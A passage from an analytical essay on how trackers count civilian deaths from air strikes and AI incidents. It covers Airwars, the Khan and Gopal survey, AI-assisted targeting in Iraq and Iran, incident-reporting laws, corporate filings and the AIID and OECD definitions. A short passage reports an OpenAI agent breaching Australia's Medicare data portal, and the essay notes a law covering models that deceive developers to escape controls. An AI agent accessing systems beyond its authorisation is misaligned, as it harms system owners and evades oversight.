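The process could work, as it did when Airwars supplied coordinates for a series of strikes on the Syrian town of Tabaqa. The coalition searched its log, found three matching strikes and reversed its earlier rejection. It accepted one death and one injury, though local people had reported 10 to 20 deaths.

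These 70 cases aren't typical of all allegations. They were probably harder than average, since the coalition had asked for help with them. Airwars was also judging how the coalition had treated Airwars's own work. Some of the rejected claims may have been wrong, but closing a case before the requested answer arrives is bad practice whether or not the claim is true.

The coalition's count of civilian deaths remained far below Airwars' estimate. By March 2022 the coalition had acknowledged at least 1,437 deaths, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* (2022). Airwars' *U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* puts the toll at 8,264 to 13,360. Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that the military has since given Airwars coordinates for 341 incidents it acknowledges, covering roughly 1,400 deaths.

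Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the discloser can stop. In December 2018 the coalition stopped publishing the dates and places of its strikes, and Airwars found it much harder to match claims to strikes.

### A ground survey of 103 strike sites

Airwars and the coalition mostly worked from a distance, but Khan and Gopal (2017) investigated on the ground for *The Uncounted*. They covered three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of Mosul. They visited the site of every air strike during ISIS rule there, 103 in all. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images, and checked each allegation with local officials.

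They then gave the coordinates to the coalition, since the Iraqi air force had also bombed these places. Air force analysts compared each site with their strike log and called it a "probable" coalition strike if the log listed a strike within 50 metres.

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged within 50 metres | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
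| Logged within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |

By either measure, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal concluded that the real rate was 31 times the official one.

The figure of 31 is less certain than the finding that the official rate was too low. The stricter group had only 30 strikes, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 8 percent, though that would still be about 12 times the official rate. The figure also compares strikes on built-up places with strikes across the whole country, including open ground where few civilians lived. Khan and Gopal thought their sample was, if anything, too favourable to the coalition, because it left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians.

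A comparison from Qaiyara avoids this problem. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force none. Khan and Gopal found 43 in the town centre alone. Two of the dead were Riam and Daoud, aged eight and five, who had hidden under a staircase. No public database had recorded their deaths, so outside monitors had missed them too.

The survey also suggests that whoever fired the weapon does not always have good records. The analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's water plant, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. But Khan and Gopal found that the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. In September 2015, a strike on two houses in Mosul killed four members of the Razzo family. The coalition posted footage of the strike and described it as an attack on a car-bomb factory. Within six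 weeks an internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left the family out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight".

Airwars (2017) noted that the coalition had not publicly responded three weeks after the survey appeared. But the American general in charge of the air campaign had already told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would require both his view from above and theirs from the ground. That seems right, and it supports a narrower case for disclosure than Columbia's. Official records are most useful when outsiders can check them strike by strike, but they are a poor substitute for outside investigation.

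### AI in two American strikes

The military may not even have recorded whether AI helped to choose a target. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A strike in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by reporters from Airwars and The Independent, examined whether any military had previously admitted such a death.

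The death itself is well established. The Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night's strikes, and al-Rawi's brother has its letter of condolence. There is also good evidence that AI played some part in the operation. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said that month that the military had used computer vision, through a system called Project Maven, to help identify the targets.

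The claim that the system helped select the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi is an inference. It is reasonable if Moore was describing all 85 targets, but she may not have been. Nobody has produced evidence that an error by the AI caused the death.

The military's answers leave it unclear whether AI was used in targeting this strike. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never checked for AI use. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined what technology was used to choose the target. Recording that technology seems feasible, since the US agency that runs Maven already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence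 products.

Far more people died in a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. The dead included more than 150 schoolchildren and over a dozen teachers, according to Alaska Native News' *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (2026).

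The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post). By 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages (*Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, KABC, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released them at the end of the month.

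In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible. That may well be true, but PressTV, an Iranian broadcaster, invented dozens of strikes in Somalia, and Iran was a party to the war, so a tracker would want the original source before relying on the report.

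Airwars reported that the US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's Claude, to help with targeting in Iran. That report doesn't show that AI played a part at Minab, since an old map or a human mistake could have put a school on a target list without it. The inquiry may have determined whether AI was involved, if its investigators looked into it.

### What the law makes AI companies report

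Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what triggers a report and most of the deadlines. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) adds New York's 72-hour limit and the dates when the two state laws begin to apply.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
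| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 on the original timetable |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
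| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU has moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. Providers don't have to file reports on high-risk systems until the law classifies them as high-risk, so the European date for reporting could also slip.

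Companies don't have to make these reports public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the Californian reports, must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. ODNI published similar figures in 2016, and outsiders will probably have the same trouble matching the totals to events they know about.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The only trigger that doesn't require actual harm is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would probably not qualify, nor would a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

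H.R. 9333, a broader proposal introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many terms, including vulnerabilities, hazards, accidents and misuse, and set out a path to federal incident reporting. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the bill starts with voluntary measures, so it wouldn't immediately give companies a deadline.

A case from Australia shows how much can fall outside these laws. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

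The direct effects may have been minor, but for about three months nobody in the Australian government could find out. Officials who don't know about a breach have no reason to preserve access logs, check what an intruder read or changed, or warn the operators of similar portals. By September they had to reconstruct what had happened in June, partly from what the company told them. The delay also distorts any outside count, because a tracker would have recorded nothing in June and then a new incident in the autumn.

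A 72-hour rule would have brought the news in June, but only if it had covered the breach. Because nobody was killed or injured, the breach would have had to meet California's test for deception and catastrophic risk. That seems unlikely, and even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California. A duty to notify the organisation whose system an agent has entered would have helped Australia much more than a duty to notify the developer's home state.

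### Liability and the case for starting with security

Companies know more than anyone about how their systems fail, yet they contribute very little to public databases. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks the main reason is liability. Anyone who sues a company has to establish a harm, and their lawyers would look for a candid internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. An engineer at either company who wants to start recording harms can expect the legal department to object.

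McGregor notes that companies collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents. Officials and companies have exchanged information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both sides usually benefit from it. Collecting evidence of injuries is politically harder. The US consumer safety regulator had to fight for its power to publish data on dangerous products, and opponents still contest that power. McGregor hopes governments would develop the necessary staff and systems by handling security reports, then expand the scheme to other harms.

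This plan would make the people with less leverage wait. A company whose model leaks data already has commercial reasons to investigate, and its customers are often other companies that can demand answers. People who lose a job or a loan because of a model's score have no such leverage. A scheme limited to security would leave them out, and nothing guarantees that the second stage will happen.

McGregor's advice to companies might improve their products, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to count incidents. If records of harm pass through lawyers, courts may treat some of them as privileged, and lawsuits would then reveal less.

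Broader duties are also more practical than he suggests. The American duty to report self-driving crashes covers injuries involving software and is unrelated to security. Crash reports also suggest a way around the liability problem, because a company can report that a car hit something while the system was on without admitting that the system was at fault. A law could similarly require an AI company to report that a user died after certain conversations, and leave a court or coroner to determine the cause. Lawyers would still use the reports, but a company would find it harder to justify keeping no record.

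Any duty to disclose incidents would need to include a good way for the public to complain to the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If a company only has to report what its own software detects, its reports will omit much of what its users notice.

### What companies tell their investors

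Publicly traded American companies must already tell investors about material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this duty leads companies to disclose AI harms.

The researchers combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risk warnings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could see whether it had warned of that type of risk.

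| Warned of this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 show how incidents can be matched to company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had warned of that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and the filings mentioned no such risk before or after.

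Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. To check whether this was simply because companies warn about more kinds of failure, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. After shuffling, 29 percent of the social harms had a prior warning, compared with 1 percent in the real data. Their explanation is that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it.

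Warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But warning that AI "may" cause a type of harm is different from reporting that it did. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. When a company had already warned of the risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

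The study covers a minority of AI incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which was private, was involved in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It is also not known how often companies warn about harms that journalists never found.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to other people, even when those harms cost the company nothing. They add that regulators could fine companies for such harms, and that investors would then want to know about them. They cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But those operators had to disclose actual safety records, whereas most of the AI companies wrote general warnings. For someone counting incidents, a requirement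 to name specific events would be more useful than a longer list of risks.

### Recording requests, refusals and silence

A tracker can ask questions and record what happens, even though it can't force anyone to answer. Airwars could check the coalition's conduct years later only because it had saved the coalition's requests and its own replies. For each incident, an AI tracker could likewise record whom it asked, the date and wording of its request, and whether the organisation answered, refused or had said nothing by a fixed deadline.

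The wording of the question matters, because an honest official could answer "Did AI cause the error?" differently from "Did any AI system help to select the target?" It also helps to ask what records exist, since "we found no sign of AI" means little if nobody records when AI contributes. When an answer changes, as it did over al-Qaim, the tracker should keep both versions with their dates.

Once these notes cover many incidents, readers could see which companies usually reply, how long they take and which kinds of question they avoid. Silence about a single incident is poor evidence of guilt, since an organisation may ignore a false allegation as readily as a true one.

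AI involvement needs its own field, separate from whether the harm happened, with "unknown" as a permanent option. Otherwise editors will feel pressure to guess, and some charts will count a blank as a "no". For al-Qaim, the entry would list the death as confirmed, AI's role in that night's operation as officially stated, and its role in the strike that killed al-Rawi as unknown. Editors could then calculate the total using the Bureau's rule for disputed civilians. Al-Rawi would add 0–1 to the count of civilians killed in AI-assisted strikes, because an official had made a specific statement about that night's targets. Minab would add nothing to either end of the range until someone produced evidence about that strike, but its entry would note that the question was still open.

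## What counts as one incident and who counts as harmed

Two trackers can agree on what happened in a strike and still publish different civilian death counts. Suppose missiles hit a house and kill two women, a child and five men in their thirties, and nobody knows anything more about the men. A tracker that treats the dead as civilians unless a source says otherwise, as Airwars does in Gaza, will record eight civilian deaths, while one that assumes men of fighting age are combatants will record three. More witnesses to the explosion wouldn't bring the figures closer together, because the difference comes from how each tracker classifies the men.

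### What "militant" and "civilian" meant

News reports of drone strikes in Pakistan usually divided the dead into "militants" and "civilians". American officials used both words without defining them. Grut and Shah found that the two categories only loosely followed the law. In practice, reporters and trackers called someone a militant if anybody alleged a link to an armed group, and a civilian if nobody did.

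Under the law of armed conflict, a link to an armed group does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Civilians are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about how long they lose that protection, and about which members of an armed group have a continuous combat role that makes them targets at any time. An official could therefore call a shopkeeper a militant for selling food to the Taliban, while his neighbours could look at the same sales and call him a civilian, perhaps adding that it was dangerous to refuse. Grut and Shah suggest reading "militant" and "civilian" as "moral categories of who should and should not be killed".

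A strike on Barmal, in South Waziristan, on 12 July 2011 received unusually detailed coverage, but the dead still cannot be classified with confidence. Unnamed officials called them militants. Pakistan Today described five "youngsters" who were "associated" with the Haqqani network, an armed group allied with the Taliban, and named three of them. An Urdu newspaper quoted a university professor who had taught one of the dead and remembered him as innocent, intelligent and devoted to his studies. Whether the dead count as militants depends on how the term is defined.

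| Definition | The five dead at Barmal |
|---|---|
| Anyone with an alleged link to an armed group is a militant | 5 militants |
| Any man of military age near the target is a combatant | Probably 5 combatants |
| Only people who fought, or had a continuous combat role, were lawful targets | Unknown |
| Anyone under 18 is a child, whatever their links | Unknown, because "youngster" is not an age |

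Grut and Shah counted the three named youngsters among their "strongly identified" militants because their rules treated a name as strong identification. They also decided that the professor's praise did not count as a report that the student was a civilian. Both decisions are defensible, but a name only establishes who died. The professor probably knew little about what his student did in Waziristan, so his praise is weak evidence that the student was a civilian, and the word "associated" is equally weak evidence that he fought.

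### The rule on military-age men

In May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that, according to several administration officials, the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Some officials defended the practice as common sense, arguing that people found with a senior al Qaeda figure were probably up to no good. Others, outside the CIA, were troubled enough by the agency's figures to complain to the White House.

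The practice made a low civilian count very likely, no matter how many civilians the strikes killed. A dead man could be cleared only if someone investigated, and the United States rarely had anyone on the ground in the tribal areas. A civilian whom a drone operator had mistaken for a fighter would therefore usually be counted as a fighter.

When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its figures in July 2016, it said that military-age men could be non-combatants and that the government did not count all such men near a target as combatants. The practice might have changed, or it might never have been as automatic as the newspaper's sources suggested. The office didn't publish how many of its 64 to 116 non-combatants were adult men, a number that would have shown how much of the gap with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism came from the definition.

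### Two datasets of the same wars

Political scientists have similarly disagreed about what makes an event. The two general conflict datasets, UCDP and ACLED, are both based largely on news reports, but their codebooks set very different conditions for counting an event.

| | UCDP | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| What is an event? | An organised group or a state uses armed force and somebody dies | Political violence or a protest, plus some non-violent developments |
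| Deaths required | One per event, and 25 in at least one calendar year for the conflict it belongs to | None |
| Who must take part? | An organised actor that coders can identify | Almost anyone, including rioters and unidentified gunmen |
| If nobody knows who attacked | Coders hold the event back from the yearly dataset | Coders include it with an "unidentified" actor |
| Number of deaths | Low, best and high estimates | One cautious figure, with a standard number such as 3 or 10 if reports give none |

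If unidentified gunmen killed three farmers in northern Iraq and a Turkish jet bombed an empty hillside nearby, ACLED would record two events and UCDP none. If a witness later named the gunmen's group, UCDP could add the killings, provided the group had killed at least 25 people in any one year.

In the EU asylum agency's figures for Iraq, ACLED records 794 battles and UCDP records 234 events. Much of the gap arises because ACLED counts exchanges of fire that kill no one and UCDP does not, although the periods covered also differ. The gap therefore need not mean that UCDP missed hundreds of deadly fights.

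Kristine Eck compared UCDP and ACLED in her 2012 paper *In Data We Trust?*. Her main concern was uneven quality control in ACLED, which she found could bias research. She thought ACLED's main advantage was its coverage of non-violent events. Eck worked at Uppsala University, where UCDP is based, but anyone could check her examples against the sources. In 2023 Clionadh Raleigh, ACLED's founder, and two colleagues published a broader comparison of conflict datasets. They argued that differences in scope, sources and coding produce very different pictures of the same countries, and that narrow inclusion criteria hide a lot of instability.

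Arguments about coding errors are partly separate from arguments about what to include. Eck was right that errors such as placing a battle in the wrong district matter, and they can be corrected. Whether to include a riot without deaths depends on what the user wants to know. UCDP is a better guide to how deadly a war is, while ACLED is a better guide to how unsettled a country is.

### Two definitions of an AI incident

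The AIID and the OECD have similar definitions, partly because the same people worked on both. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the category "issue" after the AIID's review queue filled up with reports of dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China. The three were also advising the OECD, which settled on "hazard" for roughly the same idea.

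The table compares the definitions in the AIID's current guide with those in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD.

| Term | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | An incident is an "alleged" harm or near harm | An AI system "leads to" harm; no mention of allegations |
| Near harm | Incident | Hazard |
| AI's role | A system is "implicated" | Development, use or malfunction leads to harm "directly or indirectly" |
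| Harm | To people, property or the environment, which editors read broadly | To health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
| Harm that hasn't happened | Issue, which also covers harm that nobody has detected | Hazard, if it could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Deliberate misuse | Included | Included |

The definition omits "alleged", but the incidents in AIM, the OECD's monitor, are allegations as well. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the press reports behind them.

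The treatment of near harm has a larger effect on totals. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if an outside factor prevented the harm, which excludes cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD calls any near miss a hazard. Some cases would probably be classified as follows.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously | Incident | Hazard |
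| The robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down | Usually not an incident | Arguably a hazard |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who cloned a voice | Incident | Hazard, unless the customer's distress counts as harm |
| Researchers show that small changes to a street sign can fool an algorithm | Issue | Hazard |
| A company illegally copies novels to train a model | Probably out of scope | Incident |

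Perset and Aranda would count the case of the novels, because they include harm from developing a system and give copyright infringement as an example. Atherton and McGregor would not, because they exclude events in which AI is merely the destination for the data. Both positions are reasonable, since the OECD wants to inform governments about everything AI development does to people's rights, whereas the AIID is meant to show how AI systems cause harm.

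### The AIID's five questions

Atherton and McGregor turn the AIID's definition into five questions, and a new incident should pass all of them:

- Is there a specific event, or a series of events that someone can trace?
- Is an AI system identifiable, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did it lead to harm, or to near harm that was credible?
- Does at least one source adequately support the essentials?

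Editors judge cause with a "but-for" test, which lawyers also use. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or authority to act. If a company's AI programme leaks employees' data because of badly set passwords, the answer is yes, and the event is out of scope. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

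The test works well when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, but it is much harder to apply when AI makes an old kind of harm easier. Fraudsters were phoning grandparents and pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning existed. Some victims of voice-cloning scams would have paid without the cloned voice, and an editor can't tell which ones. The guide would sensibly include these cases, but the AIID's count of scams then includes some that AI didn't cause.

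### AI in the Iran war

AIM's entries from the first weeks of the US-Israeli war against Iran are a hard test for both definitions. An Iranian drone struck an American military site at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, killing at least four soldiers and wounding 18. The summary in OECD's *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* describes the drone as "likely using AI for navigation and targeting". The explanation below it states as fact that the drone is an AI system, and the title in effect does the same.

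The guess may be right, but many long-range attack drones can fly to fixed coordinates without AI. FACT UK's *AI, conflict & civilian harm* cites a Financial Times report that Iranian military journals had identified AI as a direction for future development, which suggests that its use was not yet routine. Under the AIID's test, an editor would need a source establishing that this drone, or at least this model, used AI.

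OECD's *US Military Deploys AI-Enabled LUCAS Suicide Drones Against Iran* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It covers cheap attack drones that the United States copied from an Iranian design. AIM labels their use an incident, even though AI's exact role "is not fully detailed" and the entry doesn't identify anyone the drones killed or injured. The entry's explanation refers to weapons "causing or capable of causing" injury or death, but under the OECD's definitions, a weapon that is only capable of causing harm is a hazard.

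The clearest mistake involves Merops, an American system that uses AI to find and intercept hostile drones. OECD's *US Deploys AI-Powered Merops Anti-Drone Systems to Middle East to Counter Iranian* (2026) labels the system's deployment an incident because Iranian drones had already killed people. Merops was supposed to stop such drones, and the deaths would have happened without it, so the event fails the but-for test. It is hard to see how Merops led to the deaths even indirectly.

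The entry for the school at Minab has the opposite problem. The summary in OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes 165 to 180 civilian deaths to a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude". Yet the severity field contains "AI hazard", and the explanation states that no harm has occurred. AIM's software gives an event the most common label among its articles. Most of the six articles attached to this entry are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and only one is labeled "incident".

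The AI Incident Database's record, *Incident 1492*, is more careful. It calls the targeting system "purportedly AI-enabled" and says that it was "reportedly implicated". One of the record's two reports, a Guardian article by Baker (2026), disputes that Claude was to blame. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* argues that human choices over many years led to the strike and that language models had nothing to do with the targeting.

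In the autumn, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review, and PressTV's September account of the inquiry seems to be based on the same investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the review as finding four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline mentions only the last. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that the Maven system had recommended the school as a target.

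Baker and Bloomberg could both be right, because Maven is more than a language model. It might have recommended the school from old data without Claude's involvement. The but-for test is still hard to apply. The strike would have happened without AI if human analysts had used the same outdated images and made the same mistake, but not if they had spent hours on the target and noticed the children. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, an editor should say only that officials reportedly listed AI among the causes.

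That is evidence about this particular strike, so Minab now belongs in the range for civilians killed in AI-assisted strikes. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. Under the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's rule for disputed civilians, the strike would add 0 to the low end of the range and 157 to the high end.

Neither definition excludes intended, lawful harm. If AI guides a missile that kills an enemy soldier, the death counts as an incident, so a more effective weapon will produce more incidents. AIM's entry for Kuwait lists the dead soldiers under "workers" and "government". A casualty recorder such as Iraq Body Count would leave them out as combatants, but AIM has no category for combatants. Such deaths would be the most useful entries for someone studying how AI is changing war, but anyone using AI databases to study failures would want to exclude them.

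In early May, a reader of the AIID would have thought that AI's main role in the war was in propaganda, while a reader of AIM would have thought it was in killing people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents added to the AIID from February to April into 11 categories, none of them for weapons. His examples from the war were fake combat footage and fake pictures of captured American soldiers. Minab entered the database later, as its number shows.

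### One output, one victim or a campaign

People who agree on what qualifies as an incident can still disagree about how many there were. OECD's *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* is a single entry covering about 900 strikes. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026) is another, covering more than a thousand targets. The two overlap, since both include the death of Iran's supreme leader. Each adds one to AIM's total, as does the drone strike in Kuwait.

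The AIID has more detailed rules, which use three kinds of record:

- A variant is a separate event in which the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons. The AIID normally groups it under the first known incident.
- A campaign can be a single incident if the same people used the same tools on the same targets for one purpose.
- A constituent event is one part of a campaign, such as a particular fraud. It can have its own record as well if its date, victim or consequences make it useful to find separately.

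McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 because they expected generative AI to sharply increase the number of incidents. If a chatbot gives a thousand people the same dangerous advice for the same reason, the AIID can keep one incident and add the other cases as variants. This stops the database from filling up with copies, but it also means that a harm to a thousand people can count the same in the total as a harm to one person.

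The rule on campaigns has the reverse effect, because an event can appear both in its own record and inside the campaign's. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link the two records and not to create one for every post, image or target. Suppose scammers show one fake video in 40 advertisements and defraud 3,000 people, one of whom loses her house and sues the platform. The AIID might have two incidents, one for the campaign and one for her case. It would also be correct to count one video or 40 advertisements as outputs, or 3,000 people as victims.

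The AIID's Bulgarian records show how much the definition of an incident affects the numbers. The database counts a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles that promoted a political party as one incident, but it counts three advertisements that misused the faces of well-known Bulgarians to sell health products as three. Listing the advertisements separately makes sense for retrieval, since someone looking for one of those people should be able to find the case. But a chart of these records would give health scams three times the weight of political manipulation, regardless of how many people each reached.

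Perset and Aranda accept that many minor incidents could together amount to a serious one, which is why their definition covers a "series of events", but they don't say how many it takes. If a pricing algorithm overcharges a million customers by a dollar each, that might count as a million incidents or as one serious incident, or it might go unnoticed.

Casualty recorders have had to decide what counts as one strike, and the Bureau's cutoff of an hour or a couple of miles was fairly arbitrary. But they could always count people instead. If one tracker records two strikes with five deaths each and another records one strike with ten, both have ten dead. Since a person dies only once, two trackers with enough evidence can match their lists name by name.

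A fixed unit, such as one death, also lets monitors compare harm before and after a military adopts an AI system without explaining each death. In November 2026, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reported that civilian harm in Somalia had increased when the American military introduced Maven for AI targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Shabibi didn't need to prove that AI had selected any particular victim. But this kind of comparison can't easily separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as the looser rules for strikes in Somalia that President Trump approved in 2017.

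AI trackers can also count people when the harm is death, injury or arrest, but much of what they record has no obvious person to count. The AIID lets editors enter "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know and check what is true, as a harmed interest. That may fairly describe what a fake war video damages, but trackers can't add it to a count of deaths.

Its list of harmed parties can't be used to count victims either. The Minab record has 13 entries in that field, including "Students", "Minors", "Iranian schoolchildren", "Iranian civilians" and "General public". A single dead pupil belongs to all five, so adding up the entries would be meaningless. The tags serve their purpose, which is to help people search the database.

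### Publishing AI's role, harm and certainty separately

The best response is probably to rely less on the word "incident". A tracker could have separate fields for AI's involvement, the harm, and how certain AI's role is, and let users apply their own definitions. The fields might look like this for four of AIM's entries on the war.

| Event | AI's role | Certainty about that role | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
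| Drone strike in Kuwait | Navigation and targeting | Inferred | At least 4 soldiers killed, 18 wounded |
| LUCAS drones in Iran | Not clear | Reported without details | Not specified |
| Merops deployment | Intercepting hostile drones | Reported | None linked to the system |
| Minab school | Recommending the target | Reported from unnamed officials; effect disputed | 157 killed, mostly children |

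A user looking for deaths to which AI reportedly contributed would find one event, Minab. A user who also accepts cases where AI's role is only inferred would add Kuwait, unless they were counting only civilians. A user who filtered by AIM's "incident" label would find Kuwait, LUCAS and Merops but miss this entry for Minab.

The OECD has partly done this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field records how AI was related to the event. Reporters can choose one or more answers, which include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, misuse or overreliance, and human error. Other mandatory fields cover severity and the type of harm.

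The form has no field for certainty. Someone reporting the Kuwait strike could select "contributing factor", "serious incident" and "physical", and a reader could not tell from those answers that AI's involvement was a guess. The severity scale, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", also combines whether harm happened with how bad it was. A certainty field with options such as "officially confirmed", "reported", "inferred", "disputed" and "unknown" would be easy to add and would improve the data more than most of the 22 optional fields do.

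Separate fields take time to fill in, and the AIID depends on very few editors. At 15 minutes per incident, filling in three fields for about 1,500 existing incidents would take 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Atherton and McGregor already don't require editors to research missing system names every time they edit an old record. Without a planned effort to update old records, the new fields would be complete only for recent incidents, and an apparent rise in "confirmed" cases could just reflect when editors started using the word.

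Editors would also disagree more often. Given the same evidence, two editors who both accept Minab as an incident might label it differently, one choosing "reported" and the other "disputed". A tracker would therefore need written examples and occasional checks in which two editors code the same records. Users could also more easily choose the total that suits them. For example, a company could count only officially confirmed cases, while a campaign group could include every inferred one.

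People can already do this by choosing between databases, where it is harder to notice because the definitions are in separate documents. With shared fields, a critic could repeat the calculation and see which filter produced the number. A tracker should still publish one standard total, with its filter stated beside it, because journalists will want a single figure and many will otherwise use the number of rows.

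## Why trackers that read the same reports publish different totals

Trackers can share a definition, read the same newspapers and still publish different totals. In 2012 Grut and Shah, of Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic, set out to explain why the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, New America and the Long War Journal published different death tolls for American drone strikes. With a small team, mostly students, they read the articles and other documents that the three trackers had listed for each reported strike in Pakistan in 2011, and recounted the dead.

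### How Columbia ran the recount

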